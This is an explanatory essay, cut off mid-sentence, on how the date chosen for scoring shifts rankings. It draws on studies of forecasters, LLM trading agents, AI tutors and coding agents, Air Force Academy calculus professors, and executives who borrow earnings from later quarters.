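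The forecast horizons were the same in both tests, so they can't explain why XGBoost lost its lead over persistence. But the second test also covered more years and gave XGBoost less training data in the early ones, so the updating scheme may not be the whole explanation. García Crespi and colleagues report no SARIMA score for the first test, so they measured a reversal only between XGBoost and persistence. The horizon does matter within the monthly test, where persistence wins at one day and XGBoost wins at seven.

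*Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) provides a cleaner example, using data from a company that connects businesses with repair technicians. The company's existing forecast was last year's figure for the same month, adjusted for recent growth. It ranked 2nd of 19 methods at predicting total sales, but 23rd of 25 at predicting sales to individual customers. When both comparisons used the same 19 methods and the same forecast dates, it still ranked 2nd for total sales and only 17th for individual customers.

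Total sales are easy to predict because the ups and downs of individual customers largely cancel out. In a typical month the total moves by 7% of its average level, while the median customer's spending moves by 32%. Doubling the horizon for the customer forecasts from six months to twelve hardly affected the ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the two horizons and no method moving more than three places. An evaluator who finds a ranking reversal should therefore check whether anything besides the dates has changed, including what the forecasters were asked to predict.

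### Does near accuracy predict far accuracy?

If the best forecasters at three months were also the best at ten years, a short scoring window would be enough to identify them. Little evidence exists on whether they are, because few people have made many long-range forecasts that have since settled.

PredictionBook has some of the longest records. Across 47,548 forecasts, the average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.162 at horizons under a year and 0.140 at horizons over five years. The questions differed between the two horizons, and people gave more extreme probabilities on the distant ones, many of which asked about unlikely events. This accounts for nearly all of the improvement. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* calculates that the average score would have fallen from 0.138 to 0.118 even if the stated probabilities had been exactly right. The comparison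 doesn't show whether the same people did well at both distances.

In 2023, Philip Tetlock and colleagues published a rare test of forecasts spanning decades. They scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. They had no advantage at predicting changes to national borders, even at short range, and accuracy on borders also fell faster with time. This suggests that a short-range advantage for specialists is a useful sign of which subjects experts can forecast far ahead. But this evidence compares two subjects, and it doesn't show that the most accurate individuals at five years were still the most accurate at 25.

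In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject experts estimated the risk of catastrophes up to 2100 and answered many questions about the next few years. In 2025 the organisers checked the questions that had settled and found that the two groups had been about equally accurate, and that both had underestimated progress in AI. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had no clear relationship with how likely they thought human extinction was, so the near results gave no reason to trust either the optimists or the pessimists more about the distant future. The results also can't show whether accuracy on near questions predicts accuracy on far ones, because the far questions are still open.

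Waiting for long-range forecasts to resolve may reveal less about a forecaster's skill than one would hope, because such forecasts tend to fail together. The pandemic, for example, would have affected many forecasts made in 2015 on otherwise largely unrelated subjects. So 200 ten-year forecasts made in the same year provide far fewer than 200 independent tests, and a forecaster who was right about one large event could look brilliant on dozens of questions.

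### Substitutes for waiting

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for how close they get to the median forecast of a separate group of skilled forecasters, instead of how close they get to the outcome. Ezra Karger, Tetlock and two colleagues proposed it in 2021 for questions that nobody can settle soon, or at all. If the two groups can't communicate, a forecaster's best guess at what the other group will say is often the answer that careful research would support. In an experiment on questions that did settle, forecasters rewarded this way were about as accurate as those rewarded for the outcomes.

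Scoring forecasters against a panel's median measures their ability to predict the panel. Suppose a forecaster has good reasons to put the probability of a disaster at 10% but expects the panel's median to be 4%. The forecaster will get the best score by saying 4%, and the organisers will never see the 10%. If everyone shares the same mistake, they will all get excellent scores. This is most worrying for unprecedented events, where skilled forecasters have no settled questions to learn from and may all rely on the same few arguments.

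Consistency checks test whether a forecaster's answers fit together, and they don't need a panel. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and an event can't be more likely to happen by March than by December of the same year. An inconsistent forecaster is open to sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Someone who gives 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite should be willing to pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 on each, spending $1.20 to win exactly $1. The guaranteed loss, here 20 cents, can serve as a score that is available on the day of the forecast.

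In 2024 Daniel Paleka and colleagues found that language models with more consistent answers tended to have better Brier scores. Consistency may therefore help screen out weak forecasters. But the correlation was measured on questions that settled fairly soon, and it might weaken if developers trained models to pass consistency checks.

A consistent forecaster can also be badly wrong. The forecaster who said 60% to every question in the example could pass every consistency check by saying 40% to each opposite, 15% for the end of March and 30% for the end of June. They would still finish the year with twice the Brier score of the one who said 20%.

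## Trading agents: two weeks, two decades and nine invented futures

Forecasters may wait years for a question to settle, but a trading account has a value every day. The market price of the holdings is usually a good closing value because it already reflects the gains and losses that buyers and sellers expect later. Costs that arrive after the scoring date are therefore a smaller problem for traders than for football managers, but luck is a much bigger one.

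### How long it takes to recognise a good trader

Investors often measure skill with the Sharpe ratio. This is a trader's average yearly return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns (how widely they vary). A trader who beats government bills by 8 percentage points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 16 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

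The t-statistic is the number of standard errors between an estimated edge and zero. Over T years, the standard error of the average return is the standard deviation divided by √T. For a trader with Sharpe ratio S, this gives

t = S√T.

Researchers usually look for a t-statistic of about 2, because a trader with no edge would get a result that far from zero about 5% of the time.

| Window | Sharpe ratio needed for t = 2 | Chance that a trader with a true ratio of 0.5 is ahead of the safe asset |
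|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 10.2 | 54% |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 64% |
| 1 year | 2.0 | 69% |
| 3 years | 1.15 | 81% |
| 16 years | 0.5 | 98% |

These figures assume that returns are independent and follow a bell curve, and that the trader's skill never changes. Even under these assumptions, 16 years is optimistic for an edge of 0.5, because the t-statistic would average 2 by then and half of all traders with that edge would still fall short. A trader with that edge needs about 31 years to have an 80% chance of reaching 2.

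Checking the account more often doesn't add evidence about average returns. Going from yearly to daily returns divides the average by about 252 (the number of trading days in a year), divides the standard deviation by √252, and multiplies the number of observations by 252, and these three changes cancel out. A two-week contest that records every account each minute still has only two weeks of evidence about average returns. Making many independent bets a day can give a skilled trader a much higher Sharpe ratio, which would take less time to detect, but bets on the same market are rarely independent.

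To rank two traders, we apply the same formula to the gap between their returns. Suppose their Sharpe ratios are 1.0 and 0.5 and their returns are equally volatile. If their returns are uncorrelated, it takes 32 years of data for the gap to reach t = 2. If they hold similar assets and their returns have a correlation of 0.9, about three years are enough, because most of the random variation cancels out.

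### Six months of success, retested over twenty years

Published tests of AI traders have often been far shorter than this. Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, list one system that its developers tested for three months on three stocks. They built a testing framework called FINSABER and used it to re-examine two agents, FinMem and FinAgent. In both, a language model reads prices and news about a stock and decides each day whether to buy, sell or hold. The original evaluations of these agents had covered six months and five or six stocks.

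FinMem's developers reported a 23% gain on Microsoft between October 2022 and April 2023, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.44. Li and colleagues compare this with another group's result for a period ending two months later, a 22% loss with a Sharpe ratio of −1.25. They conclude that small changes to the window can transform the results.

However, the extra two months can't explain the whole difference. Going from a 23% gain to a 22% loss requires a fall of about 37%, but the largest fall in the second group's run was 29%, so the two runs must already have differed before April. When Li and colleagues reran the original six months, switching from GPT-4o to the smaller GPT-4o-mini was enough to turn FinMem's profit on Microsoft into a loss, with its Sharpe ratio dropping from 0.79 to −0.55.

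The longer tests are better evidence. Li and colleagues first ran the agents on Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft from 2004 to 2024, or from when the stock began trading if that was later. Buying and holding the stock did about as well as FinMem on Tesla (Sharpe ratios of 0.63 and 0.64) and much better on Netflix (0.62 and 0.29). But all four companies were already famous successes when they were chosen for the test, which inflates the results of any strategy that holds them.

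The researchers therefore also picked stocks by fixed rules from the companies that were in the S&P 500 index at the time, including some that later left the stock exchange. Depending on the rule, this gave 63 to 91 stocks over the two decades. On randomly chosen stocks, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, against 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. On stocks that had recently risen the most, the figures were 0.38, 0.10 and 0.03. FinAgent had the highest average yearly return on these stocks, at 14%, so it would have ranked first if risk were ignored.

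FINSABER covers two decades by repeating a one-year test with a new choice of stocks each year, rather than following one account throughout. Its results therefore show that the reported advantage didn't recur on fresh cases, which suggests that luck and the choice of stocks had produced much of it. They aren't evidence that the agents' decisions led to delayed losses.

Li and colleagues also sorted the years by how the S&P 500 had done. In years when it rose by at least 20%, the Sharpe ratio was 0.61 for buying and holding, 0.12 for FinAgent and −0.19 for FinMem. In years when it fell by at least 20%, the ratios were −0.28, −0.38 and −0.97, respectively. They conclude that the agents were too cautious in rising markets and took too much risk in falling ones.

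Little evidence supports the second half of that conclusion. The index fell by just under 20% between the first and last trading days of 2022, so 2008 is the only year in the period that meets the definition of a falling market. Results from dozens of stocks during one financial crisis are closer to a single observation than to dozens of independent ones.

Both agents also ran on OpenAI models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how newer models would trade. The models' training data may have covered some of the events, which would have given the agents an unfair advantage, but they still did worse than buying and holding.

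### Nine invented futures

To stop models from remembering what the market did, *FORESIGHT-9* (Luo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests trading agents on nine invented market histories that run from July 2026 to the end of 2035. AI agents wrote the scenarios, which include a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, a run on the banks and a pandemic followed by an automation boom. A program then generated daily prices for 15 assets, including stock indices, commodities, cryptocurrencies and government bond yields. The trading agents saw each day's prices only when the simulation reached that day.

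The study tested two agent frameworks, FactorMiner and AlphaCrafter, each with two models, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The agents look for formulas that predict which assets will do well, and can change their portfolios every ten trading days. Each of the four configurations ran once through each of the nine futures, for 36 runs in all.

Luo and colleagues also froze the strategy each configuration had learned by July 2026 and replayed it over real prices from the previous six years. They compared the ranking in this replay with the rankings in the nine futures. The last column of the table shows the number of futures in which each configuration beat a rule that starts with an equal split among the 15 assets and restores it every ten trading days.

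| Configuration | Yearly return in replay | Replay rank | Median rank in futures | Futures won | Beat equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorMiner, DeepSeek | 21.6% | 1 | 4 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| AlphaCrafter, GPT | 18.8% | 2 | 3 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| FactorMiner, GPT | 17.2% | 3 | 1 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| AlphaCrafter, DeepSeek | 16.1% | 4 | 2 | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The median rank correlation between the replay and the futures was −0.80, so the past ranking was typically nearly reversed. The correlation ranged from −1.0 to +0.8 across individual futures.

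A correlation of −0.80 is weak evidence when there are only four configurations. Four configurations can finish in 24 orders, and 4 of those orders have a correlation of −0.80 or lower with any given ranking. Chance would therefore produce such a result one time in six.

The nine futures aren't nine independent tests either, because Luo and colleagues compared all of them with the same past ranking. If the configurations had finished in the same order in every future, the nine correlations would have been identical and amounted to a single comparison. The past ranking was also uncertain. The winner's returns had a standard deviation of about 17% a year, so its six-year average has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. That is larger than the 5.5-point gap between first and last place, although the error on the gap would be smaller if the configurations' returns moved together.

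The result also depends on the measure. When Luo and colleagues ranked the configurations by Sharpe ratio instead of total return, the median correlation was −0.20 and the mean was about zero. The data therefore support the claim that past rankings were a poor guide to the invented futures, but not that an investor should pick the configuration that came last.

The two rankings also differ in more than window length. The replay covers six real years, and the futures cover nine and a half invented ones. In the replay, each configuration used a fixed strategy on the same prices it had learned from, which could reward a strategy that merely fitted the past. In the futures, the agents kept learning and faced prices they had never seen. Any of these differences could have changed the order.

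A cleaner test would use only the invented futures and change only the scoring date. Luo and colleagues have released the runs, so anyone could rank the four configurations within each future at the end of 2027, 2030 and 2035.

The comparison with simple rules doesn't depend on the replay. The equal-split rule beat 31 of the 36 agent runs. A second rule, which puts more money into assets whose prices have recently moved less, also beat 31. The equal split gained an average of 70% across the nine futures. Buying the same assets in equal amounts and never trading again gained an average of 22% and beat 3 runs.

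Part of the rules' success may come from how the program generated prices. It set each asset's price at the end of every stage of a scenario, then added random movements within the stage that had to cancel out by its end. An asset that had risen above its path was likely to fall back, so regularly selling what had risen and buying what had fallen was profitable. Luo and colleagues warn that their result doesn't measure what such rules would earn in real markets. In the replay of real prices, the equal split returned 19.2% a year, which would have put it second among the agents.

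One profitable run also shows how little we can learn about an agent from its final balance. In the energy-crisis future, AlphaCrafter with DeepSeek gained 86%, but by the end it had discarded all its prediction formulas and its holdings had drifted towards an equal split. The equal-split rule gained 93% in the same future.

### Seventeen days with real money

Alpha Arena is a live contest run by the research company Nof1. In its first season, Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives without human help. The models made a decision every two or three minutes and could trade with borrowed money. The season began on 18 October 2025, and Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* gives the closing date as 3 November.

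Ross (2025) reports in *Zero alpha* that DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3-Max had both more than doubled their money by about 27 October. A week later, most of the profit was gone. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen won with $12,231, DeepSeek came second with $10,489, and the other four models lost between 42% and 59%. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* puts the worst loss, GPT-5's, at more than 62%.

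While the two leaders were still far ahead, Ross had simulated a trader that made random bets with similar borrowing. It matched the best model's profit about 10% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence for skill, because any of the six models could have been the lucky one. If six random traders bet independently, the chance that at least one does this well is 47%. The models often held similar positions, so the true figure is probably between 10% and 47%.

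The next season moved to US stocks. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro led on the first day. Grok 4.20 won two weeks later with a return of 10% to 12%, and Finviz's *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models In Live Stock Trading* says it was reportedly the only model to make a profit. Shortly after the close, AIgazine put the first season's top two, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.1, at about $5,950 each, again from a $10,000 start. Anyone who had picked either of them based on the first season's results would have lost about 40%, though this isn't a pure test of luck because the market had changed along with the dates.

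A larger record supports the same conclusion. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 500 agents that users had set up to trade cryptocurrency derivatives in the summer of 2026, mostly with pretend money at live prices. The rank correlation between agents' results in one period and the next was 0.018, almost exactly what chance would produce.

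Barton and colleagues also found that tiny differences in timing could matter more than the agents' design. They ran pairs of identical agents on schedules 15 minutes apart. In one pair, one agent lost $88 and the other made $21. In another, one made $9 and the other lost $75.

Profits also depend on where an agent trades. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a test in which six models traded real money on two prediction markets for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, but the average loss on Polymarket was 1.1%. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that profit reflects the timing and size of a model's bets as well as the quality of its forecasts, and they prefer to score the probabilities directly.

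### The case for short live tests

The best argument for a live contest is that nobody knows the answers yet. A model trained in 2025 may have read how Tesla's shares did in 2022, and researchers usually can't check. Invented futures also avoid this problem, but their prices may not behave like real ones. A live test uses a real market, with real fees and competitors.

This protection limits the test to a short window, because only the months since a model's training are safe to use. By the time enough months have passed, few people may still care about that model. Alpha Arena tested GPT-5 in October 2025, and less than a year later Luo and colleagues were testing GPT-5.6. At that pace, no model will stay current long enough to build a 16-year record.

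But a short test can reveal other things, such as risk, much sooner than average returns, which are unusually hard to measure. Frequent measurements improve estimates of how widely returns vary, though not of the average. Under the same simple assumptions as before, 17 days of hourly returns give the standard deviation to within about 3.5%. Real prices have calm and volatile spells, which makes the estimate less precise, but a contest of this length can still separate a cautious trader from a reckless one.

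Nof1 used its early runs mainly to compare behaviour. Qwen consistently made the largest bets, often several times the size of GPT-5's, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever bet on a price falling. Several models misread the market when the prompt listed prices from newest to oldest, even though a note explained the order. Trading fees dominated the results of early versions because the agents kept taking profits too small to cover them. Nof1 warned that its season was too short to identify a best trading model.

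Barton and colleagues say that this kind of behaviour can be read within a day, whereas results take weeks. In their records, agents typically borrowed as heavily to trade the most volatile assets as to trade the least volatile. This is a clear weakness whether or not the agents made money that month.

Short tests can also compare two versions of the same decision. Barton and colleagues took 6,400 positions that agents had opened and closed over about seven weeks, and calculated what each would have earned with automatic exits at a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The exits improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points per position (interval 0.21 to 0.57). The estimate is fairly precise because both versions start from the same trade and use the same prices. About 60% of the improvement came from avoiding the worst losses. They tried 16 exit rules, and the average position lost money even with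 the best one.

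## Tutors and coding assistants scored during use and afterwards

No market price shows how much a pupil has learned or how easy a program will be to change next year, so people who evaluate tutors and coding assistants tend to score what they can see during use, such as correct answers or finished features. These scores leave out what the pupil can do once the help stops and how easily the code can be changed for the next task.

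### Practice with a chatbot, then an exam without it

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) tested two GPT-4 tutors in high-school maths classes. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and GPT Tutor had prompts designed to protect learning. A third group of students had no AI. Nearly a thousand students took part, and the material made up about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades.

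In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, students who practiced with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher during practice than students without AI, and those with the guarded tutor scored 127% higher. After losing access to the AI, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. Students who had used the guarded tutor avoided most of this loss.

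If students without AI score 100 at each stage, the plain chatbot's students score 148 in practice and 83 afterwards. A school that counted only practice would therefore choose the plain chatbot over no AI, while one that counted only the exam would choose no AI. But the guarded tutor's students outscored the plain chatbot's at both stages, so a school choosing between those two products would have chosen correctly with either score. Its main mistake in relying on practice scores would have been to overestimate the benefit, because the guarded tutor's 127% gain in practice was followed by no clear gain in the exam.

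Bastani and colleagues attribute the results to students using the plain chatbot as a crutch. This fits the difference between the two tutors, since both ran on GPT-4 and only one had safeguards. The results are therefore better evidence about the effects of a tutor's behavior than about AI tutoring in general, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

### Newer tutoring trials

More recent trials have found gains in tests taken after the tutoring. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for GCSE science, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16, either to the AI tutor Medly or to their usual revision. After adjustment, the Medly group averaged 13.95 marks in the post-test and the other group averaged 11.39. The difference of 2.56 marks (95% interval 1.39 to 3.73) is a third of a standard deviation.

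Of the 929 students who took the first test, 31% didn't take the second (33% of the usual-revision group and 28% of the Medly group). The trial understates Medly's benefit if the usual-revision students who dropped out were mostly weak, and overstates it if they were mostly strong.

*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam. AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains, meaning the gains differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. The AI tutors never saw the post-test and were instructed in their prompts not to speculate about its contents. This guards against one form of front-loading, in which a tutor that knows the questions raises the score by teaching the answers.

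*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a smaller trial with 165 students in five UK secondary schools. Students who chatted with the AI did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors on every outcome the team measured. But expert tutors checked each of the AI's messages before sending it and changed more than a character or two in nearly a quarter of them, so the trial tested the AI under human supervision.

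All three trials are evidence that help from AI does not always leave students worse off. They are weaker evidence about how long the benefits last, because each trial gave students only one post-test. Testing the same students again months later would show whether the gap between the groups grows or shrinks.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers a much longer period, from 2020 to 2025. It measures how much students retained from earlier unsupervised study, using 6,698 answers to maths questions from supervised tests in which they couldn't use AI. Retention fell as AI became available, and the paper attributes the drop to students who let AI complete their practice problems.

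The software chose these retention questions at random, so the decline can't come from a change in how it picked questions for each student. But nobody randomly assigned students to use AI, and students in 2025 may have differed from students in 2020 for other reasons, including the pandemic. The decline is therefore weaker evidence of causation than the classroom experiment.

### Professors ranked by this course and the next

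Human teachers can also look better or worse depending on when they are scored. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy. Their main results concern introductory calculus, which every student must take before a series of compulsory courses in maths, physics and engineering. They ranked calculus professors twice, by their students' results in calculus and by the same students' results in those later courses.

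Comparing professors is usually difficult because good students may seek out particular teachers. At the academy, students couldn't choose their professors in compulsory courses. The registrar placed them in classes at random, after spreading women and recruited athletes evenly. Carrell and West checked the placement with 160 tests of whether classes differed in ability more than chance would allow. Four failed at the 5% level, fewer than the eight expected by chance.

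Other features of the academy also make the comparison fairer. Every calculus class had the same syllabus and sat the same exam at the same time. One professor marked question 1 for all students, another marked question 2, and so on, so a generous marker couldn't raise only their own class's scores. Students with a poor calculus professor still had to take the later courses, so weak students couldn't drop out of the second ranking by choosing easier subjects.

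To separate the two effects, Carrell and West put scores in every course on a common scale and adjusted for students' earlier achievements. They then looked for differences that recurred across a professor's classes, since a single class may do well by luck. They did this for calculus scores and then for scores in later courses, grouping students by their calculus professor both times. As a check, they also estimated the effect of *later* professors on calculus grades. It was almost exactly zero, as expected when students take calculus first and are placed at random.

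Calculus professors had a small effect on students' scores, both in calculus and later. A professor one standard deviation above average at raising calculus scores raised them by about 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect on later scores, measured the same way, was about the same size. But the professors who raised calculus scores most were largely different from those who raised later scores most. The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.68, and the professor who ranked last for later scores ranked seventh for calculus scores.

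Student ratings had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the early calculus ranking and −0.31 with the later one. The professor who came last for later results was sixth in the ratings. Even professors whose students gave high marks for "amount you learned in the course" tended to have worse later results. Students filled in these ratings before they had taken the courses that would test what they had learned. AI developers face the same problem when they train chatbots on user ratings.

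Random assignment makes this strong evidence that professors cause differences in both sets of results. But it doesn't remove luck, and the evidence that the two rankings are truly opposed is weaker than it looks from the −0.68 figure. Carrell and West's direct estimate of how the two effects vary together is equivalent to a correlation of only about −0.15, with a 95% interval too wide to rule out any relationship.

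The rankings look more opposed than this partly because of how the model handles luck. Some classes did well or badly for reasons unrelated to the professor, and the model estimated that this luck was nearly the same size in calculus as in later courses. Such luck can't explain why a class does better in calculus than it does later, so the model raises its estimate of the professor's effect on calculus and lowers its estimate of their effect on later courses. This would make the two rankings negatively related even if the true effects were unrelated.

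Teaching experience provides better evidence of a reversal, because the model's estimates weren't produced using it. Professors with more than three years' experience were 0.79 standard deviations lower than the others on the calculus measure and 0.66 higher on the later one. Both differences are statistically significant, though they aren't independent of each other, for the reason given above. Together they show that students of experienced professors did better in later courses than their calculus results suggested.

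Carrell and West can only speculate about the reason. All calculus professors saw the exam in advance, so newer ones may have taught mainly what it covered while experienced ones taught more broadly. Students who got a disappointing calculus grade may also have worked harder afterwards. The first explanation would be front-loading, though perhaps without any intention to game the score. If the second is right, the later results partly reflect students' reaction to the early ones. Keeping the exam secret from a random half of the professors would help separate the two explanations.

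### Two fast months with Cursor

Coding assistants leave code behind. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. The study dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file in the project's public history.

The comparison group was 1,380 projects that didn't adopt Cursor during the study. He and colleagues matched them to the adopters on programming language, age and activity, including monthly activity over the previous six months, so that fast-growing projects were compared with other fast-growing projects. They then compared how much each adopter changed with how much similar projects changed over the same months. This removes fixed differences between projects and trends that affect all of them.

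In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected. They also made 55% more commits (saved sets of changes) in the first month and 14.5% more in the second. After two months there was no significant gain in speed. The changes to the code lasted longer:

| Outcome | Average change after adoption | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% | No |
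| Lines added | +28.6% | Yes |
| Duplicated lines | +7.0% | No |
| Warnings from automated checks | +30.3% | Yes |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | Yes |

The complexity measure estimates how hard the code is to follow. Much of the increase in complexity and warnings came from having more code. In a separate model that accounted for the size and pace of each project, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but code was still about 9% more complex than in similar projects without it.

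Cursor would have looked excellent in a two-month trial and much less impressive in a longer one. But the study doesn't show a full ranking reversal, because adopters' speed returned to roughly what it would have been without Cursor, and they kept the extra code from the first two months. Whether they were better off depends on the value of that code, which line counts don't measure.

He and colleagues also found that projects slow down after their code becomes more complex or produces more warnings. They calculate that cancelling Cursor's effect on speed would take roughly a threefold increase in complexity or a fivefold increase in warnings. The actual increases were far smaller, so these problems probably explain only part of the slowdown. Some developers may also have lost interest in Cursor. The speed gain persisted in months when developers were still editing a project's Cursor settings,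 though those may have been busy months anyway.

The main weakness of the evidence is that the projects chose when to adopt Cursor. A team might install a new tool just as it starts a large feature, and some of the early burst would then have happened without the tool. The matching and the study's checks on earlier trends reduce this worry, but they can't rule out a plan that hadn't yet affected the project's activity. The data also end in August 2025, so they describe older tools.

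### Agents that inherit their own code

Benchmarks can give an agent the next task without waiting months for a real project to need it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents write programs from scratch and then extend them as the requirements grew, with 196 stages across 36 problems. The agents passed all the core-function tests in 64.6% of first stages but only 35.5% of last stages. None of the 15 models passed every test at every stage of any problem.

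Their code also became messier. Orlanski and colleagues measured "erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions, and found that it rose in 77% of runs, compared with 53% of human-written projects. But erosion had almost no relationship with whether an agent passed the next stage (a correlation of −0.018). Instructions to write cleaner code cut GPT-5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages it fully solved also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. If cleaner code helps later, the benefit didn't appear within the three to eight stages of these problems.

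Later stages may also be harder, so falling scores don't prove that the inherited code was at fault. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by having the agent do each later task twice, once starting from code that the project's human developers had written for the earlier tasks and once from code it had written itself.

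The test used 100 sequences of three tasks from real Python projects, with five coding systems and two models. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they started from their own code than when they started from the developers' code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain this gap, because on the first task, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction. When agents also had to keep all the earlier features working, they succeeded 19.6% of the time from their own code and 33.6% from the developers' code.

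Earlier mistakes caused almost all of this drop in performance. In 68% of cases, the agent's own code was already failing tests from an earlier task when the next one began. In one project, Claude Code (running on a DeepSeek model) split some input incorrectly in the first task, then reused the same faulty logic in the second and failed that too. It solved the second task when it started from the developers' code. When the agents' own code passed all the earlier tests, they did about as well with it as with the developers' code, scoring 56.6% with their own and 54.3% with the developers'.

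Thorough tests on the first scoring date can reveal many of the problems that coding agents' work causes later, so a better measure would help more than a longer window. This may not hold over years of work, or for human developers, who have to read the code. The projects studied by He and colleagues slowed as complexity rose, but an agent may cope with complicated code that would exhaust a person.

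### Do the rankings of coding agents change?

Pan and colleagues' results contain small changes of rank but no convincing reversal. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Code solved 53 of the 100 first tasks and OpenHands solved 52. On later tasks that also required earlier features to keep working, OpenHands led by 29% to 24%. Luck can move these scores by much more than Claude Code's one-task lead. For example, Mini-SWE-Agent solved 43 of the first tasks in one run with a DeepSeek model and 50 in another, from the same starting code. Agentless came last on both first and later tasks with both models.

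Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, found a better candidate for a reversal. They had agents work through 98 larger tasks in seven projects, with each agent building on its own earlier changes. Models that scored over 80% when each task started from correct code scored at most 38% when the work was continuous. The models kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate but broke more and more of the old ones.

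To describe each agent's progress, Deng and colleagues fitted its cumulative score after *x* units of work with the curve

y = a(1 − e^(−bx)).

The agent initially gains ab per unit of work, and its rate of progress is multiplied by e^(−b) with each further unit. Gemini 3.1 Pro started faster, but GPT-5.3 Codex lost a smaller share of its speed with each unit and finished with the higher average score, 28.9% against 23.3%. Since Gemini's curve starts more steeply and finishes lower, the two must cross, so an evaluator who stopped early enough would have ranked Gemini first. Deng and colleagues don't say where the curves cross. If they cross after only one or two tasks, Gemini's early lead has little practical importance and could easily be luck.

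### When the early score is good enough

In all these cases, the help has a lasting effect on a student's knowledge or a program's code. An early score can still be the right one if the help will always be available. For example, few people test accountants on long division, because they always have a calculator.

The classroom experiment gives a rough idea of how permanent the help would have to be. Suppose a student does a share u of all later work without AI, and the two effects stay the same size. The plain chatbot then changes the student's average result by

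48(1 − u) − 17u = 48 − 65u percent.

This is positive as long as the student does less than about 74% of the work unaided. The calculation treats practice problems as the work itself, and it would overstate the chatbot's benefit if years of reliance made the 17% loss larger. It also leaves out that people need some knowledge of their own to notice when the AI is wrong. Schools have another reason to prefer the exam score, because they assign practice problems so that students learn and have no use for the answers.

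An early score can still mislead when help is always available, if the damage is in the work itself. Pan and colleagues' agents were available for every task, and they still did worse with their own code because they had to build on its faults. The early score is safe to use if the code will soon be thrown away, as with a quick prototype, or if someone can easily repair it. In Pan and colleagues' test, only 1.9% of the tasks that began with inherited failures ended with every test passing. But the instructions covered only the new task, so this figure doesn't measure how well agents can repair old code when asked. A team that expects much better models next year might reasonably accept some faults now and leave the repairs to those models, provided it keeps the tests that would reveal them.

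## Executives who know the date on which they are judged

The newer calculus professors may have favoured the exam without meaning to, but a chief executive about to sell shares has an obvious motive to raise this quarter's profits at the expense of later ones. The executive also usually knows the sale date well in advance.

### Borrowing from next quarter

Stein (1989) showed in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* that executives who want a high share price may inflate earnings every quarter even though investors see through it every time. Many economists in the 1980s had doubted that this motive mattered. They argued that executives gain nothing by inflating earnings, because investors can't be fooled systematically.

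In Stein's model, a company's natural earnings have a lasting part, which drifts up and down, and a one-off part, which lasts one quarter. Investors see only the total, so they treat a good quarter as partial evidence of a good future. The manager can secretly raise this quarter's earnings by "borrowing" from next quarter's at a bad rate, for example by neglecting clients or charging prices that will drive customers away.

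Suppose the manager can add 4 to earnings now at a cost of 6 next quarter. Natural earnings average 100, the discount rate is 2% a quarter, and investors expect half of any surprise to last.

If the manager takes this deal every quarter, the company reports 100 + 4 − 6 = 98 on average, which is 2 less than it would without the deal. Investors expect the borrowing, so they add the 2 back and estimate natural earnings correctly.

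Now suppose the manager refuses the deal once. The company still has to absorb the 6 from last quarter, so it reports 94. Investors can't see the refusal, so they add back the usual 2 and conclude that natural earnings were only 96. They lower their forecast for every future quarter by half of that shortfall of 4, which takes 2/0.02 = 100 off the company's value of about 4,900.

A manager who sells a fraction π of their shares straight after the earnings report therefore gains from borrowing, in proportion to their stake,

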